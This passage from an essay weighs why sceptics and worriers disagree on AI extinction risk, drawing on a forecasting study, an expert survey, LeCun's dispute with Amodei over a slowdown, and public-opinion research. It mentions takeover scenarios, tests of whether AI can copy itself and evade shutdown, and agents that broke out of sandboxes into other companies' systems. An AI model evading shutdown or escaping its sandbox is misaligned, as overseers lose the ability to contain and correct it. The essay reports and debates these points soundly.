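The third row matters most for views about intelligence. The sceptics gave a slightly higher figure than the worriers, when they should have given a much lower one if they doubted that AI would ever become very capable. They also thought AI was more likely to solve a famous mathematical problem than the worriers did. The list of problems included the Millennium Prize problems, and AI has since solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. But the median sceptic had put the risk at 0.12% if AI succeeded, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. By the sceptics' own estimates,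 AI's success in mathematics in 2026 should therefore barely have changed their minds about the danger.

That was a ten-minute forecast, and people are not very good at predicting how they will react to news. Several worriers expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but then lowered those estimates because of new interest in AI policy.

### What the gap was about

No single event before 2030 would resolve much of the disagreement between the two groups. One of the most useful questions was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

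Part of the reason is arithmetic. A sceptic who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't also think she has a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 1% by 2030, because her estimate today should then be at least 20% of 1%, or 0.2%. So anyone with a very low estimate must expect to keep it, and almost any question about the near future will look unimportant to her in advance.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap mainly to disagreement over four longer-term questions. One is how long AI will take to go from beating people at most mental work to beating them at everything relevant. The sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people and that robotics would progress slowly. The worriers expected AI to speed up its own development, and thought it could pay or trick people into doing physical work for it.

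The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead it to kill everyone. One sceptic pointed out that many people dislike cockroaches, but nobody has tried to hunt down every one. The worriers replied that an AI might kill people without hating them, by using up what they need to live, much as people have done to other animals. Another disagreement was about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One sceptic noted that about three quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live in the countryside by subsistence farming, so more than seven million people might survive there even if the rest of the world did not. The sceptics also had more faith that governments would act in time.

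Only the question about timing is directly about what AI will be able to do, and even agreement on that might not bring people's views about the risk closer together. When the researchers asked how an economic boom with growth above 15% would affect the risk, ten participants said the boom would raise it, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought a boom would be evidence that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be evidence that dangerous AI was near.

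The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The researchers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in wellbeing. The worriers gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worriers put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries, so much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about timing.

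The disagreements on these questions reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers started from the animal species that died out after people arrived. In one recorded call, a sceptic said that the world is too complex for events to follow anyone's theory. The worrier he was talking to asked why nearly all of the surprises should turn out well for people, and neither persuaded the other.

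Views about intelligence may affect how people respond to the comparison with extinct animals, because it treats a more intelligent species as a threat to any less intelligent one. Someone who thinks minds can't be ranked would find this less convincing. The researchers didn't measure participants' views of intelligence, so nobody can say how much of the gap those views explain. The project also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and the two groups differed in profession and social circle as well as in opinion.

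### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

A different explanation is that many AI experts have never come across the case for worrying. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. Of those who responded, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although the idea is central to the argument that AI might seek power. People who knew it better were less likely to say catastrophic risks are overstated.

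That correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Familiarity may not cause the difference, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each participant one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and compared their opinions before and after. Any changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, since each passage had only about 22 readers and took less than five minutes to read.

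Field describes two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off and that the risks are exaggerated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to believe the opposite. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

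| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

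Safety researchers were more confident than academics that existing methods can produce AGI, by 1.17 points. The two groups differed by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn AI off. These experts therefore disagreed more about control than about capability, as in the forecasting project. But the safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

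The camps also overlap. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both.

### Profession and money

Jobs may shape the opinions in the table, but people also choose jobs that suit their opinions, and few would go into AI safety if they thought AI was harmless. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for work in the same field, yet Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about AI and LeCun isn't worried. Neither profession nor technical expertise can explain that difference.

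To explain why others worry about AI risk, LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, and he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded". The forecasting project gives some support to the idea that social circles matter. Apart from one question about economic growth decades from now, the most informative news for each group was that people like themselves had changed their minds. Since this was equally true of sceptics and worriers, it is no reason to trust one side more, and a belief that spreads among friends can still be correct.

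Money does not easily explain why several heads of AI companies supported a slowdown in September 2026, since it would slow their own products. Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for a global slowdown in AI development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace. They could still have a financial motive, because a slowdown that applies to everyone protects whoever is already ahead. Three days after the essay, Nvidia's chief executive said "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Money explains Nvidia's position more easily, since the company sells the chips that AI companies need.

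LeCun's interest is harder to work out. Limits on all AI research would hurt his company, AMI Labs, but limits on the largest language models might give it time to catch up.

### LeCun against the slowdown

Amodei's argument for a slowdown doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. He wrote that AI was improving too fast for efforts to prevent harm to keep up. Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) describes his proposal as a coordinated slowdown to give people time to understand the risks.

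LeCun responded partly with claims about intelligence. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he told an audience in Seoul on October 12 that an AI takeover was science fiction and that today's AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces knowledge people have already built up. These claims don't rebut Amodei's position, because he wants to slow the building of later systems.

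LeCun's other argument in Seoul does address those later systems. He said that AI will improve gradually, in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take charge. If he is right, people will see problems coming and have time to fix them. But gradual progress is reassuring only if people fix problems faster than new ones arise, which Amodei doubts.

He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aviation is a good model, but regulators inspect and approve an airliner before it carries passengers. Amodei asked for something similar in his essay, with independent auditors checking whether companies meet safety standards. Both men agree that standards matter, but they disagree about whether the standards will be ready in time if nobody slows down.

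LeCun also told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. He said the agents had done what they were asked to do, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. His explanation implies that better engineering could have prevented the break-ins. It is less reassuring about future systems, because he also thinks many of the AI companies building them don't understand cybersecurity.

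### What officials said

Some American officials have said things that resemble the sceptics' arguments. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the hacking of Hugging Face the "responsibility of OpenAI management", which is close to LeCun's view. But Bessent said this in September, before LeCun's interview came out, and blaming a company's managers doesn't require any opinion about how intelligent its AI is. Their agreement on this one point is very weak evidence that either man influenced the other.

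President Trump's remarks are just as hard to trace to an argument. The Associated Press reported that on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported later that month that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", so the change was limited.

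Trump's condition for accepting guardrails was about China, and someone could share it however intelligent they thought AI was. The company heads' appeal, the summer's hacking incidents and voters' worries could all have contributed to his change of tone, but we can't tell which did from the order of events. Better evidence would be an adviser's account of what persuaded him, or a draft policy that changed after a particular briefing.

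### What changes the public's mind

Arguments about AI risk seem to change ordinary people's views only a little. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises a study of about 570 people. Participants' estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3% when they saw only arguments for it. When they also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. The answer format (text box, slider or buttons) also affected both their first estimates and how much those estimates changed, so a shift of this size is hard to interpret.

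People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk can be far more worried than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 people was a 70% chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe loss of human power if its development continued unimpeded. The median in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, though that question didn't assume unimpeded development. People who chose to attend this event are unlikely to represent the public. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of being asked twice.

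Both studies tested arguments about danger, so they don't show whether people worry less when they think AI is unintelligent. An experiment could test this by showing one randomly chosen group LeCun's statement that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, showing another a neutral statement, and asking both how worried they are. It should also ask about fraud and job losses, because people reassured about a takeover might wrongly feel safer about those too. If people's estimates of the risk typically varied by about 25 percentage points, the experiment would need roughly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a five-point difference.
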